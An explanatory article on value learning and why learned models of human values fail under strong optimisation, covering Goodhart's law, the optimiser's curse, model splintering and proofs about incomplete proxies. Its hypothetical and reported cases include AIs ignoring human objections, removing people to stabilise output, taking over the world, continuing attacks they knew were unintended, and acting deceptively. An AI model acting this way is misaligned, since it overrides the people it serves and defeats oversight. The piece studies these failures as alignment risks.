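# Gradual value learning: the risk that an AI changes society before it understands human values

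## What it means for an AI to act on a learned model of human values

In value learning, an AI infers what people value from evidence such as their choices, ratings or instructions, and acts on what it has inferred. Researchers proposed it because writing the goal into the machine by hand works badly for goals as broad as making people's lives better. But the evidence is always limited, so the AI's model of human values fits the conditions the evidence came from and may fit others poorly. A powerful AI acting on that model could change society a great deal before anyone finds out where the model is wrong. Gradual value learning is a proposed remedy in which the AI changes the world in small steps and people correct it between steps.

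### Why nobody can write human values down in full

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the older way of building AI the standard model, in which people fix an objective and the machine searches for the actions that best achieve it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that this approach fails outside laboratories and simulated chessboards because people are very unlikely to state their real objectives completely and correctly. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell said in October 2026 that a laboratory robot that can only roll around the building can safely obey a command like "go to the lift", because a person can foresee most of what it might do. That is no longer true when the machine has more options.

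Russell names the problem of incomplete objectives after King Midas, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) opens with the same myth. Midas did want gold, but his wish that everything he touched turn to gold made no exception for food, and he starved. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares gives the example of a machine told to cure cancer by finding a process that eliminates cancerous cells. Unless the programmer thought to rule it out, the machine could choose a process that kills the patient, since that also eliminates the cells.

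There are several reasons to doubt that a more careful programmer could succeed. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, takes up Nick Bostrom's point that philosophers cannot agree on how to restate a value like happiness in other abstract words, let alone in computer code. The list of things people care about is also very long. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare the problem to contract law, where the parties never manage to provide for every circumstance. A programmer also cannot work through the list one item at a time, because realistic decisions depend on a vast number of interacting variables, as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out. Even a complete list would not settle what to do when aims conflict. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, draws on proofs in ethics that no single formal objective can meet every reasonable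 demand at once.

### What the machine learns from

Even if people cannot state their values, they can reveal them through what they choose, avoid, pay for and complain about. Russell treats such behaviour as the ultimate source of information about human values. AI companies rely heavily on narrower evidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer shows people pairs of outputs, records which they prefer, and trains a neural network to predict such choices. The developer then trains the AI to produce outputs that the network scores highly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a partial encoding of human values. Other methods start from written principles, which an AI applies to generate the training feedback.

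All of this evidence is consistent with more than one account of what people value. A man who eats a second slice of cake may love cake, or he may wish he had more willpower, and his behaviour doesn't show which. Cross and colleagues cite a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that nobody can deduce the preferences of an imperfectly rational person from behaviour alone. An AI also needs an assumption about how people make mistakes, and if that assumption is wrong, more data of the same kind will not correct it.

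### Acting while still learning

A machine never finishes learning human values, so it has to act on incomplete knowledge of them. *Superintelligence 21*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, compares the machine to someone who wants to help a friend without knowing what she needs, and who acts on a best guess while continuing to learn more.

Daniel Dewey turned this into a design in 2011, and Bostrom adapted it in his book. The machine has a pool of candidate utility functions, each of which assigns every possible state of the world a number for how good it is. It also assigns each candidate a probability of being the right one, which it revises as evidence arrives. Petersen gives the example of a machine that assigns 3% probability to one function, U1, and 17% to another, U2. It then estimates value as the weighted average 0.03·U1 + 0.17·U2 + … over the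 whole pool. Bostrom's example is a machine whose goal is to realise whatever values someone has written down and sealed in an envelope. He points out that learning changes the machine's guesses about the contents but not its goal.

*Value learners and wireheading* uses a more everyday example, a drone that has to bring its owner a sandwich either at work or at home. Invented numbers can show how what the drone has learned affects what it does. Suppose it is 70% confident that the workplace is correct, a correct delivery is worth 10, a wrong one is worth 0, and asking the owner subtracts 1. Flying straight to the workplace has an expected value of 7 and asking first has a value of 9, so the drone asks. At 95% confidence, flying straight there is worth 9.5, so the drone doesn't ask. The calculation doesn't check whether the 95% is justified, so a machine that is confidently wrong about what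 people want will act without consulting them.

Russell built a wider programme on the same idea. He proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from human behaviour. He and his colleagues study this as an assistance game, in which a human who knows the goal acts alongside a robot that does not know it, and the robot learns from what the human does. Under suitable assumptions, such a robot never does worse in expectation by letting people switch it off. It also tends to leave alone features of the world whose value it does not know, which Russell calls "minimally invasive" behaviour. But uncertainty makes a machine cautious only while it can still learn more from people. If no further evidence can arrive, a machine that is uncertain between several objectives behaves exactly like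 one that is certain of their average.

A value learner also differs from a machine that only seeks approval. Suppose an owner calls some actions "friendly". An approval seeker would try to hear the word as often as possible, by trickery if that worked. For a value learner, as *Superintelligence 21* explains, the word is evidence of what the owner values, and tricking the owner into saying it would make that evidence less reliable. Present systems fall somewhere between the two. Their developers build a model of human judgement from evidence, as a value learner would, and then train the AI to score highly on that model.

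### Six terms, with one household as the example

Suppose a family lets an assistant program plan its dinners. The *true value* of a dinner is how good it is by the family's own standards, counting taste, health, cost and time together at the table. The *value model* is the program's current estimate of that value, learned from the family's ratings out of ten for sixty past dinners. A *proxy* is any measurable or learned stand-in for true value that an AI is set to increase, such as the rating out of ten. The value model also becomes a proxy once the program starts choosing dinners to maximise it. The *observed range* is the set of conditions that the evidence covers. Here it is ordinary weeknight cooking, so the program has no ratings for extremely expensive dinners.

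*Optimisation strength* is how far an AI shifts its choices towards whatever scores highest. A program that picks the better of two familiar recipes optimises weakly, while one that searches every possible combination of ingredients optimises strongly. Cross and colleagues define this mathematically, starting with a probability distribution p over states of the world that describes what would happen without the AI. One of their examples, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies the probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)), where g(x) is the score the AI's value model gives x and k is the optimising power, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. At k = 0 the distribution is unchanged, and as k grows, probability concentrates on the top-scoring states.

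*KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution q has moved from the old one:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log₂( q(x) / p(x) )

The KL divergence is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of each option's new probability divided by its old one. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. Suppose the family used to rotate evenly among four dishes, which the value model scores at 1, 2, 3 and 4. At k = 1, the best-scoring dish turns up 64% of the time and the divergence is 0.63 bits. At k = 10, the family eats almost nothing else and the divergence is very nearly 2 bits, the most that four equally likely options allow. If the family started with a million equally likely recipes and ended up always eating the same one, the divergence would be about 20 bits. The divergence measures only how far the choices have moved from the starting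 habits, not whether the chosen recipe still resembles anything the family has marked.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy can track what it stands for over many years, then stop doing so once someone uses it as a target. The best-known statement of this came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks looked for a measure of the money supply that moved steadily with national income, so that they could control inflation by controlling the measure. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it for purposes of control. A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which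 held the conference, identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to the law.

Goodhart meant his law as a throwaway line and based it on limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put it in a more quotable form in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Radix UK's *Big data* gives the everyday example of teaching to the test, where exam results improve but pupils don't necessarily learn more. In these cases, people change their behaviour in response to the target. A learned value model can also fail without anyone gaming it, because optimisation reaches conditions where no one has checked the model.

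### The argument for going gradually

These pieces make up an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. The value model is incomplete. It rests on limited evidence, and it omits or misjudges some of what people care about.
2. The value model is reliable only within the observed range.
3. Strong optimisation leaves the observed range, because the highest-scoring states are often unlike any that people have experienced.
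4. Large changes can come faster than correction. An AI with enough reach can alter society before people have noticed an error and fixed it.
5. So an AI should change things gradually while it learns.

People disagree about whether human values are a fixed thing that an AI could model, though almost no one thinks a machine has a complete model of them or will soon have one. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that values differ between people, conflict, and change over time, partly under the influence of AI itself. If he is right, the model will always need correcting. Others answer that an AI could follow principles produced by a fair process, which would not require everyone to share the same values. Großmann finds this more plausible than a single correct set of values, but thinks the difficulty then becomes defining a fair process.

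The claim about reliability is one of degree. A more capable machine should be better at predicting what people would think of an unfamiliar situation, so the range of situations it has observed may limit it less than it would a weaker machine. How much less is an empirical question, and the question matters most in situations so unfamiliar that people have no settled opinion to predict.

There is more disagreement about what strong optimisation does. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats severe failure as the plausible default for general-purpose AI under strong optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that catastrophe follows under certain conditions, but reports that most known cases of an AI exploiting a loophole in its objective have been benign, and that designers could typically fix the objective. That record is somewhat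 reassuring about weak systems in small settings, but it is poor evidence about strong ones, because a system with few options has few ways to leave the observed range.

*Position* (2026) suggests that an AI could change society quickly because it operates at scale. In its thought experiment, a chatbot with a 1% bias in each conversation towards telling people what they want to hear would measurably reduce the supply of accurate information across a whole population. The nearest real case is social media, where companies set ranking algorithms to maximise clicks and similar measures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell hold that this contributes to misinformation and polarisation, while Russell says only that it may.

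The step to gradual change draws the most varied objections. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell support it with a model in which, under certain conditions, people gain from an AI whose objective they keep updating. But Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that incremental progress in AI can itself reduce human influence over the economy, culture and the state, so slow change is not necessarily safe. Conitzer, in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, doubts that people could give useful feedback to a far more capable AI, and compares this to asking a dog whether the household should move to Japan or Turkey. The four premises are also compatible with other conclusions. Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit how hard an AI optimises, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that warns of extinction from AI, wants development to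 stop until someone has solved the alignment problem.

### An AI that means well

None of these premises requires a hostile AI. The AI may be trying to do what people want but be mistaken about what that is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) classes such cases as accidental catastrophe, in which a system carries out its task effectively but still causes what its designers were trying to avoid. Marklund and colleagues trace the danger to competence. In their example, a coding agent that manages an electricity grid's software could hardly cause a disaster by acting at random, since even getting a code change accepted takes skill, but a highly skilled agent with a slightly wrong objective could cause one.

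Deception is a different problem from incomplete knowledge of human values. In October 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, test results showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. Großmann recounts another case from 2026, in which AI agents recognised that an attack on outside computer systems went beyond what people intended, and carried on. Those agents already knew the relevant fact about what people wanted, whereas a sincere value learner lacks that fact and would act on it if someone supplied it. Feedback between small steps can therefore help a sincere learner. It protects much less against an AI that hides its aims, because such an AI could behave well at every small step until people trusted it with a large one.

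## Why a learned model of values fails in unfamiliar conditions

Even an AI that sincerely tries to learn human values can do great harm, for two reasons. A model fitted to data tends to become less accurate as conditions move away from the data. And an optimiser, which picks whatever its model scores highest, tends to pick something the model has scored too high. Either problem can occur without the other. Weather forecasts get worse with each day ahead even if nobody acts on them, and someone who buys the best-looking of ten similar used cars will on average find it slightly worse than it looked. When an AI optimises strongly for a learned model of values, the two problems combine, because the search for high scores leads it far from the data, where the model's errors are largest.

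### A model that fits its data and fails beyond it

Suppose the family's dinner program also starts to plan their free time, for x hours a week. The true value to the family is x − x²/20, because some planning prevents arguments but each extra hour removes more spontaneity than the one before. The program has data only from weeks with x between 0 and 2, and has fitted the straight line 0.9x to them. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is typical of simple models.

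| Hours planned (x) | Model's prediction | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 20 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 30 | 27 | −15 | 42 |

The error is x(x − 2)/20. Within the range of the data, the model slightly underestimates the value, by at most 0.05. Beyond x = 2 it overestimates the value, and the error grows roughly with the square of x. A program that can plan up to 30 hours a week will plan all 30, because the predicted value keeps rising with the number of hours. The predicted value at 30 hours is 27, but the actual value to the family is −15.

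Leaving the observed range does no harm at first. Between 2 and 10 hours of planning, the model's estimates of value become increasingly inaccurate, but it correctly predicts that more planning is better, and true value rises from 1.8 to its peak of 5. A program restricted to the observed range would miss nearly two thirds of the available value. The harm starts after 10 hours, but the model gives no sign of this because it predicts the same gain of 0.9 from the eleventh hour as from the first.

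The family's ratings might not reveal the problem either. If they are noisy by about a tenth of a point, the curve 0.8x + x²/20 fits them about as well as the other two formulas. All three stay within 0.1 of one another from 0 to 2 hours, but at 30 hours they give −15, 27 and 69. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can predict where a proxy will fail without a mathematical description of the gap between the proxy and the goal. In this example the gap has a known formula, so anyone can calculate where the proxy fails, but nobody has such a formula for human values.

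### The optimiser's curse

The option a model scores highest tends to be worth less than its score, even if the model, unlike the straight line, has no systematic error. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) imagine three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each with a random error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The expected disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

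The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then more likely to rank first on merit. It shrinks less than Smith and Winkler first reported. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they give an expected disappointment of 0.54 for true values of −1, 0 and 1, where the original paper had 0.22. The effect also shrinks when the errors are shared, since an error that raises every estimate equally does not change which option ranks first.

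Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a short proof that this kind of selection never produces pleasant surprises on average. Call the option with the highest estimate A and the truly best option B. Then:

estimate(A) − true(A) ≥ estimate(A) − true(B) ≥ estimate(B) − true(B)

The first step holds because B is truly at least as good as A, and the second holds because A has the higher estimate. If the estimates are unbiased, the last quantity averages zero, so the first quantity averages at least zero.

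The curse is fairly mild when every estimate is equally noisy, because the highest-scoring option is still the best bet and the only mistake is to expect too much from it. It is worse when some estimates are noisier than others. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. On average, the highest estimate among the bad five will be about $96, and an agent that trusts its estimates will choose a bad action about nine times in ten.

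Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, more strongly the noisier it is. Suppose the agent in Arbital's example expects actions to be worth around zero, with a standard deviation of $20. It would then cut a noisy estimate of $96 to about $4, but barely change a precise estimate of $12. In value learning, estimates are usually most precise near the data, so the same correction would keep an AI closer to familiar conditions.

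But the correction depends on the agent knowing how noisy its estimates are, and Arbital warns that a wide enough search will find the places where the agent has misjudged that noise. If the family's program assumed that value follows a straight line, and estimated the slope to within 0.05, it would calculate an error of at most 1.5 at 30 hours. The real error is 42. The calculated margin is too small because it rests on the same faulty assumption as the prediction.

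### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

These cases are examples of a broader problem, in which optimising a proxy breaks its relationship with the goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen.

*Regressional Goodhart* is the failure behind the optimiser's curse. A proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for high noise. The dinner the family rated highest probably scored so well partly because everyone was in a good mood that evening. Manheim and Garrabrant call this failure unavoidable because it occurs with any inexact proxy.

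*Causal Goodhart* happens when an intervention changes the relationship between proxy and goal. An official who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills may build so many that they slow the wind, making the model wrong even if it was entirely correct before building started. A cruder case is a teacher who raises pupils' marks by altering them, without changing what the pupils know.

*Adversarial Goodhart* involves other agents with their own goals. According to a well-known and possibly untrue story, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

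*Extremal Goodhart* matters most for gradual value learning. It occurs because a world in which the proxy is extremely high may differ from the ordinary worlds in which people checked it. For example, height helps basketball players, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. His extreme height came from a pituitary disorder that ordinary tall people don't have.

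Manheim and Garrabrant trace extremal failures to two causes. One is a model too simple for the wider range, as in the family's case, where the neglected term, x²/20, is at most 0.2 within the data but 45 at 30 hours. They describe the same mistake in machine learning, where a modeller assumes a simple formula because the more complicated terms are small in the observed region, and selection then moves to where those terms are large. Even a careful modeller can make this mistake, because simple formulas are less likely to fit noise, so choosing the straight line is often good practice.

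The other cause is a change of regime, in which the relationship itself changes past some boundary. Wind speed depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. A commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* gives an example. Someone's true value is x + 2y, but y has always been 10, so they have never noticed that it matters. They set out to increase x, which starts at 2, and true value rises from 22 to 30 as x reaches 10. But x and y share resources that allow a total of only 20, so every further unit of x takes away a unit of y, which is worth twice as much. When x reaches 20, y is 0 and true value is 20, lower than at the start.

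More precise measurement may reveal a neglected term, because the term has faint effects inside the observed range. It can't reveal a boundary outside that range, which doesn't affect the data at all. Somebody who knew about the shared pool could still have predicted the turn at x = 10, so an AI that understands how its world works is more likely to predict a change of regime than one that only fits curves.

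### What happens when a stronger AI searches further

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, coined the term *Goodhart's Curse* for the combination of Goodhart's law and the optimiser's curse. Let V be true value and U the proxy that an AI maximises. Options where U is far above V are unusually common among those with the highest U, so the AI can end up choosing them without trying to find loopholes. According to Arbital, the problem should get worse as AI becomes more capable, because a wider search turns up smaller mistakes. A method that improves a plan in small steps towards a higher score, rather than considering options one by one, will also move towards plans whose value the model overestimates.

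An AI can know that its model is imperfect and still act as if the model were correct. *All I know is Goodhart* points out that, without further evidence, an uncertain AI acts on the average of the possibilities, so errors that it thinks equally likely to go either way cancel out. A program that gave equal probability to the curves predicting −15 and 69 at 30 hours would average them to 27, the same as the straight line's prediction, and would still plan all 30 hours.

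An AI would choose differently if it knew more about which way its errors go. In the post's example, a factory's proxy counts straight pieces of metal, but the goal is nails. People know that an enormous output of metal pieces is much more likely to mean too few real nails than too many, and an AI that knew this would hold back. *When Goodharting is optimal* makes the related point that people fear such outcomes because they know something about their values that the reward function leaves out. Some designers would go further and have the AI assume the worst about options it is unsure of.

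Letting the AI keep learning will not necessarily bring U closer to V. Arbital distinguishes V from the formal target T, which is whatever the designers' definition of human values actually picks out. Learning brings U closer to T, but it cannot correct a mistake in T. Suppose the designers define human values in terms of human brains. An early version of the AI is unsure what the definition implies, so it pays attention when people object. A later version scans a brain in detail and finds that the best outcome under this definition is to give everyone heroin. People's objections no longer tell it anything new about T, so it goes ahead even if they tell it to stop.

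Nobody has yet convincingly stated the exact conditions under which Goodhart's Curse applies, according to Arbital. It does little damage in a case Arbital credits to Scott Garrabrant, where the proxy and the goal both follow bell curves and are positively correlated. Choosing the highest proxy is then still the best way to get a high value of the goal. But if extreme errors are much more common than extremely good outcomes, nearly all the top scores will be errors. So there is reason to be suspicious of very high scores, but how suspicious depends on facts about the errors that are seldom known.

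Yudkowsky's *Unforeseen maximum* describes a mistake people make when choosing an AI's goal. A programmer thinks of several things an AI might do, sees that a proposed goal ranks a good one highest, and concludes that an AI with that goal will do good. But the AI can consider options the programmer never imagined, and one of those may rank higher. In 2009, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should seek out data that it can learn to compress better, expecting this to lead to science and art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could meet this goal better by building devices that encrypt long, regular strings of ones and zeros and then reveal the key. The data would look random until the key was revealed, then compress to almost nothing. He thinks people overlook such options partly because they search for plans that are normal and good, so strange, worthless ones do not come to mind.

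In a *context disaster*, an AI does good while its options are narrow, then becomes more capable, and the same way of choosing leads to harm. This can happen even when people have watched the AI behave well. The family's program, for example, could pass every test before the harm occurs. While it can plan at most 2 hours a week, it plans 2, which is the best choice available. When an upgrade lets it plan up to 10 hours, it plans 10, again the best choice, and the family is happier than before. The next upgrade allows 30 hours. The program still chooses the same way, but statistical guarantees from testing apply only to further draws from the same conditions, and an upgrade that widens the options changes those conditions.

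### When concepts stop applying

In the examples so far, true value is a definite number at every point, and the model gets it wrong. Stuart Armstrong has worked on cases where the words people used to state the goal become unclear. In one of his thought experiments, an AI has learned from watching surgeons cut out tumours, with each operation scored by how few cancerous cells remained. It can copy the surgeons with a scalpel, cut more effectively with a laser, or dissolve the patient in acid. Acid scores extremely well but kills the patient, as does the cancer cure in Soares's example. A ban on everything unfamiliar would rule out acid, but it would also rule out the laser, which is better than anything in the data.

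Armstrong's AI tries to tell the two apart by looking at what else accompanied high scores. Patients whose operations had gone well survived for years and thanked their surgeons. Because they lived longer, they also paid more tax and were more likely to develop dementia. Laser surgery preserves this pattern, but acid destroys it. But if the AI preserved the whole pattern, it would also remind patients to file their tax returns and make sure they had some pain to complain about. People would still have to tell it which parts of the pattern they cared about.

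Armstrong calls the general problem *model splintering*, meaning that features that always occurred together in the data stop doing so. *Concept extrapolation* is the task of extending the old concept sensibly to the new conditions. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he describes an AI rewarded for pictures of smiling people that all have the word "happy" written on them. The distinction between the smile and the word doesn't matter until the AI learns to change the writing and can produce a frowning face labelled "happy". Its past rewards don't determine whether that picture should be rewarded. Armstrong wants the AI to notice when this happens and produce several candidate meanings, which people can help it choose between.

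Trained systems have already made this kind of mistake. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and kept going right. More practice on the original levels would not have helped, because going right always led to the coin there.

Human concepts have sometimes survived large changes. Armstrong's favourite example is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which few of the phrase's first readers had in mind. He thinks human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the boundary between humans and other animals is clear, and that they would be much harder to apply if Neanderthals were still alive. He also thinks no theory shows that concept extrapolation must work or that it must fail, so researchers will have to find out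 by experiment. The historical successes are encouraging, but the extension to votes for women took well over a century of argument, and an AI changing society quickly would need an answer much sooner. The people it consulted might not have one, since their own judgement can also fail in new conditions.

### Optimisation does not always lead to extremes

Russell has warned that a system will often push variables its objective doesn't mention to extremes, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a version of this for objectives that omit things people value. Armstrong qualifies the claim in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, using the example of an AI that makes widgets. It could make 10 by conventional methods, 15 by efficient ones, 30 by inventing new ones, 10,000 by dominating the industry, or 10^60 by taking over the world. An AI that wants as many widgets as possible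 has a reason to take over. An AI that wants 15 seems to have no reason to go beyond the efficient method, so it can leave everything else roughly as it was.

Armstrong then shows that a modest target can be dangerous too. Suppose the AI loses points according to the square of its distance from 15 widgets. Its expected score is then:

−(variance of output) − (average output − 15)²

The efficient method makes the second term zero, but accidents and late deliveries still make output vary. If the standard deviation is 2 widgets, the expected score is −4. By building spare factories and taking control of its suppliers, the AI might reduce the standard deviation to 0.1 and raise the score to −0.01. A variance that low is an extreme condition, and to reach it a powerful AI might remove people who could disrupt production. The danger depends on how much control the AI can get and how much effort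 that takes. A limited program would probably just keep some widgets in stock, and a designer could also stop rewarding improvements once the variance was small enough.

### What lies outside the observed range for a society

The family's observed range has one dimension, from 0 to 2 hours, while a society's has many dimensions and is full of gaps. Suppose ten features describe how people live, including how they earn money, who brings up children, how disputes are settled and what machines do, and each feature comes in five forms. That makes nearly ten million combinations, and people have lived under only a small fraction of them. An AI could therefore take a society outside the observed range without pushing any feature to an extreme.

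Researchers have plenty of evidence about people with high incomes, people without jobs, people who live alone and people who confide in chatbots. But nobody has lived in a country where most adults have a high income, no job and a software companion. People without jobs today live among neighbours who work, which may partly determine whether they feel free or useless. A model that added up the separate effects of income, leisure and companionship could fit present data well and still miss how they interact. The interactions would be hard to detect while few people lived that way, just as x²/20 was hard to detect in weeks with little planning.

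Institutions can also start to behave differently when conditions change. Governments depend on their citizens' work and taxes, which gives them a practical reason to take those citizens seriously. If machines supplied most of the labour and revenue, that reason would weaken, and data from before the change might not predict how courts or elections would work afterwards. An AI's own actions can also break a pattern it has learned. It might learn that families who moved to quiet villages became happier, then encourage millions of families to move, and the villages would no longer be quiet.

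Novelty alone is not evidence of harm. Reliable contraception, mass schooling and votes for women all created combinations of conditions that nobody had lived under before, and many of the people affected were glad of the change. They were like the family between 2 and 10 hours, which is well outside the old data and better off. The family at 20 hours is also outside the old data, and the program's model from its first few weeks predicts improvement in both cases.

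## What happens when the objective leaves out things people value

An AI can do harm even if it is right about everything its objective covers. Suppose the family's dinner program measures the cost and healthiness of every meal perfectly, but nobody has told it that the family enjoys cooking together. It will cut the time they spend cooking whenever that makes dinner slightly cheaper or healthier. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a mathematical model to work out when an omission like this leaves people worse off than they would be without the AI.

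### A world with limited resources

The model describes a state of the world as a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people want more of. True value U rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if its cost C is zero or less. C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum level.

People cannot list everything they care about, so they give the AI a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes they value. The AI changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, until the proxy is as high as it can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing else about its route. The AI isn't hostile, makes no measurement errors and may even value the J attributes exactly as people do.

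### Why omitted attributes fall to their minimum

Theorem 1 is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the AI could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

This proof does not depend on how much people care about the omitted attribute. The AI gives up a great deal of it even for a tiny gain in the proxy. Rohin Shah, who edits the AI safety research digest Alignment Newsletter, writes there that the AI extracts whatever resources the attribute was using and applies them elsewhere.

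The proof assumes, often falsely, that lowering any attribute always allows more of the others. A website whose community deteriorates may lose the visitors its advertisers pay to reach, and exhausted workers make more mistakes. An AI that understood this would keep the community or the workers in reasonable condition, but only as far as doing so helped the proxy.

Theorem 1 also doesn't prove that anyone is worse off, because people might value the omitted attribute so little that they would give it up for more of the others.

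### A content recommendation system

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that chooses which posts and videos to show people. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true value is the sum of the four. Because user attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure, while community well-being is extremely hard to. The designers tell the system to maximise the sum of ad revenue and engagement quality.

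The table shows one possible run, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero. The starting numbers and the route are illustrative, chosen to fit Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's description of a system that starts with high diversity and well-being.

| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
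| No spare resources left | 2.74 | 2.74 | 6 | 7 | 5.5 | 18.5 |
| Highest true value | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Past the peak | 6 | 6 | 3.74 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| Near the end | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The squares add up to 93 at the start, and the budget is 100, so the system can raise ad revenue and engagement a little without cutting diversity or well-being. After that, it has to cut one to raise the other. The early trades are favorable, because cutting well-being from 7 to 6 frees 13 units, while raising ad revenue from 2 to 3 uses only 5. Later trades are unfavorable, because raising ad revenue from 6 to 7 uses 13 units, while cutting diversity from 2 to 1 frees only 3. The system keeps trading anyway because its proxy doesn't include diversity.

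Between the last two rows, the proxy rises by 0.14, about 1% of its total gain, while true value falls by 1.86, nearly a third of its total fall from the peak. A system that stopped slightly short of maximizing the proxy would do noticeably less harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted every pair of attributes and found that true value eventually fell below its starting level whichever pair the proxy included. With the numbers above, every pair ends at 14.1. True value ends higher when the proxy covers more attributes. It ends at 10 with one attribute, 17.3 with three (slightly above the start), and 20 with all four.

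These totals also depend on adding the attributes, which lets plenty of one make up for a complete lack of another. But people might consider a rich platform worthless if all its users are miserable. If true value were instead the product of the four numbers, it would start at 168, reach 625 at the balanced point and end at zero.

### When the harm has no limit

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which an omission can make the outcome arbitrarily bad. The condition is that, for every level of true value, the states that are worth at least that much and that the cost function allows (ignoring the floors) form a *compact* set. In this model, that means the set does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely put, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

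If the condition holds, an AI given any proxy that omits something can push true value down to or below any given level, as long as the floor under just one omitted attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, this result does not hold for at least one incomplete proxy.

*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth (2026), illustrates this with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y, and possible states satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If an AI maximises happiness alone and beauty cannot go below zero, it ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at 0, for a total of 4.25.

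Lowering the floor on beauty makes the outcome much worse. If beauty can fall to −5, happiness rises only to 4.32, and true value is −0.68. If beauty can fall to −100, happiness is still about 4.32, since it can never reach 4.33, and true value is about −95.7. With the lower floor, the AI destroys another 95 units of beauty to gain less than a hundredth of a unit of happiness.

The same example shows how the proof works. Compactness guarantees that there is a happiest state among the possible states worth at least zero. Here, that state has happiness of about 4.318 and beauty of about −4.318. If the floor is any lower, the AI can give up a little more beauty for a little more happiness, but every possible state with more happiness than that is worth less than zero. So true value becomes negative and stays negative as the floor falls further. The same argument works with −10 or −1,000 in place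 of zero.

In another of Neth's examples, which lacks compactness, x + y can be at most 5, true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. Each unit of x that the AI gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much. Leaving x out of the proxy therefore does no harm, because true value rises however much x the AI trades for y.

The outcome therefore depends on whether trades between attributes eventually do more harm than good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that they do if returns diminish and some further assumptions hold. As an attribute grows, the value gained from each extra unit of resources spent on it must shrink towards zero. The value of each attribute and the resources it requires must not depend on the levels of the others, and an extra unit of an attribute must always require at least some fixed minimum of resources. Diminishing returns are common. For example,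 a tenth coat is worth less to most people than their first. The assumption that attributes don't affect one another is less plausible, but the proof shows only that these assumptions are sufficient, so the harm could occur without them.

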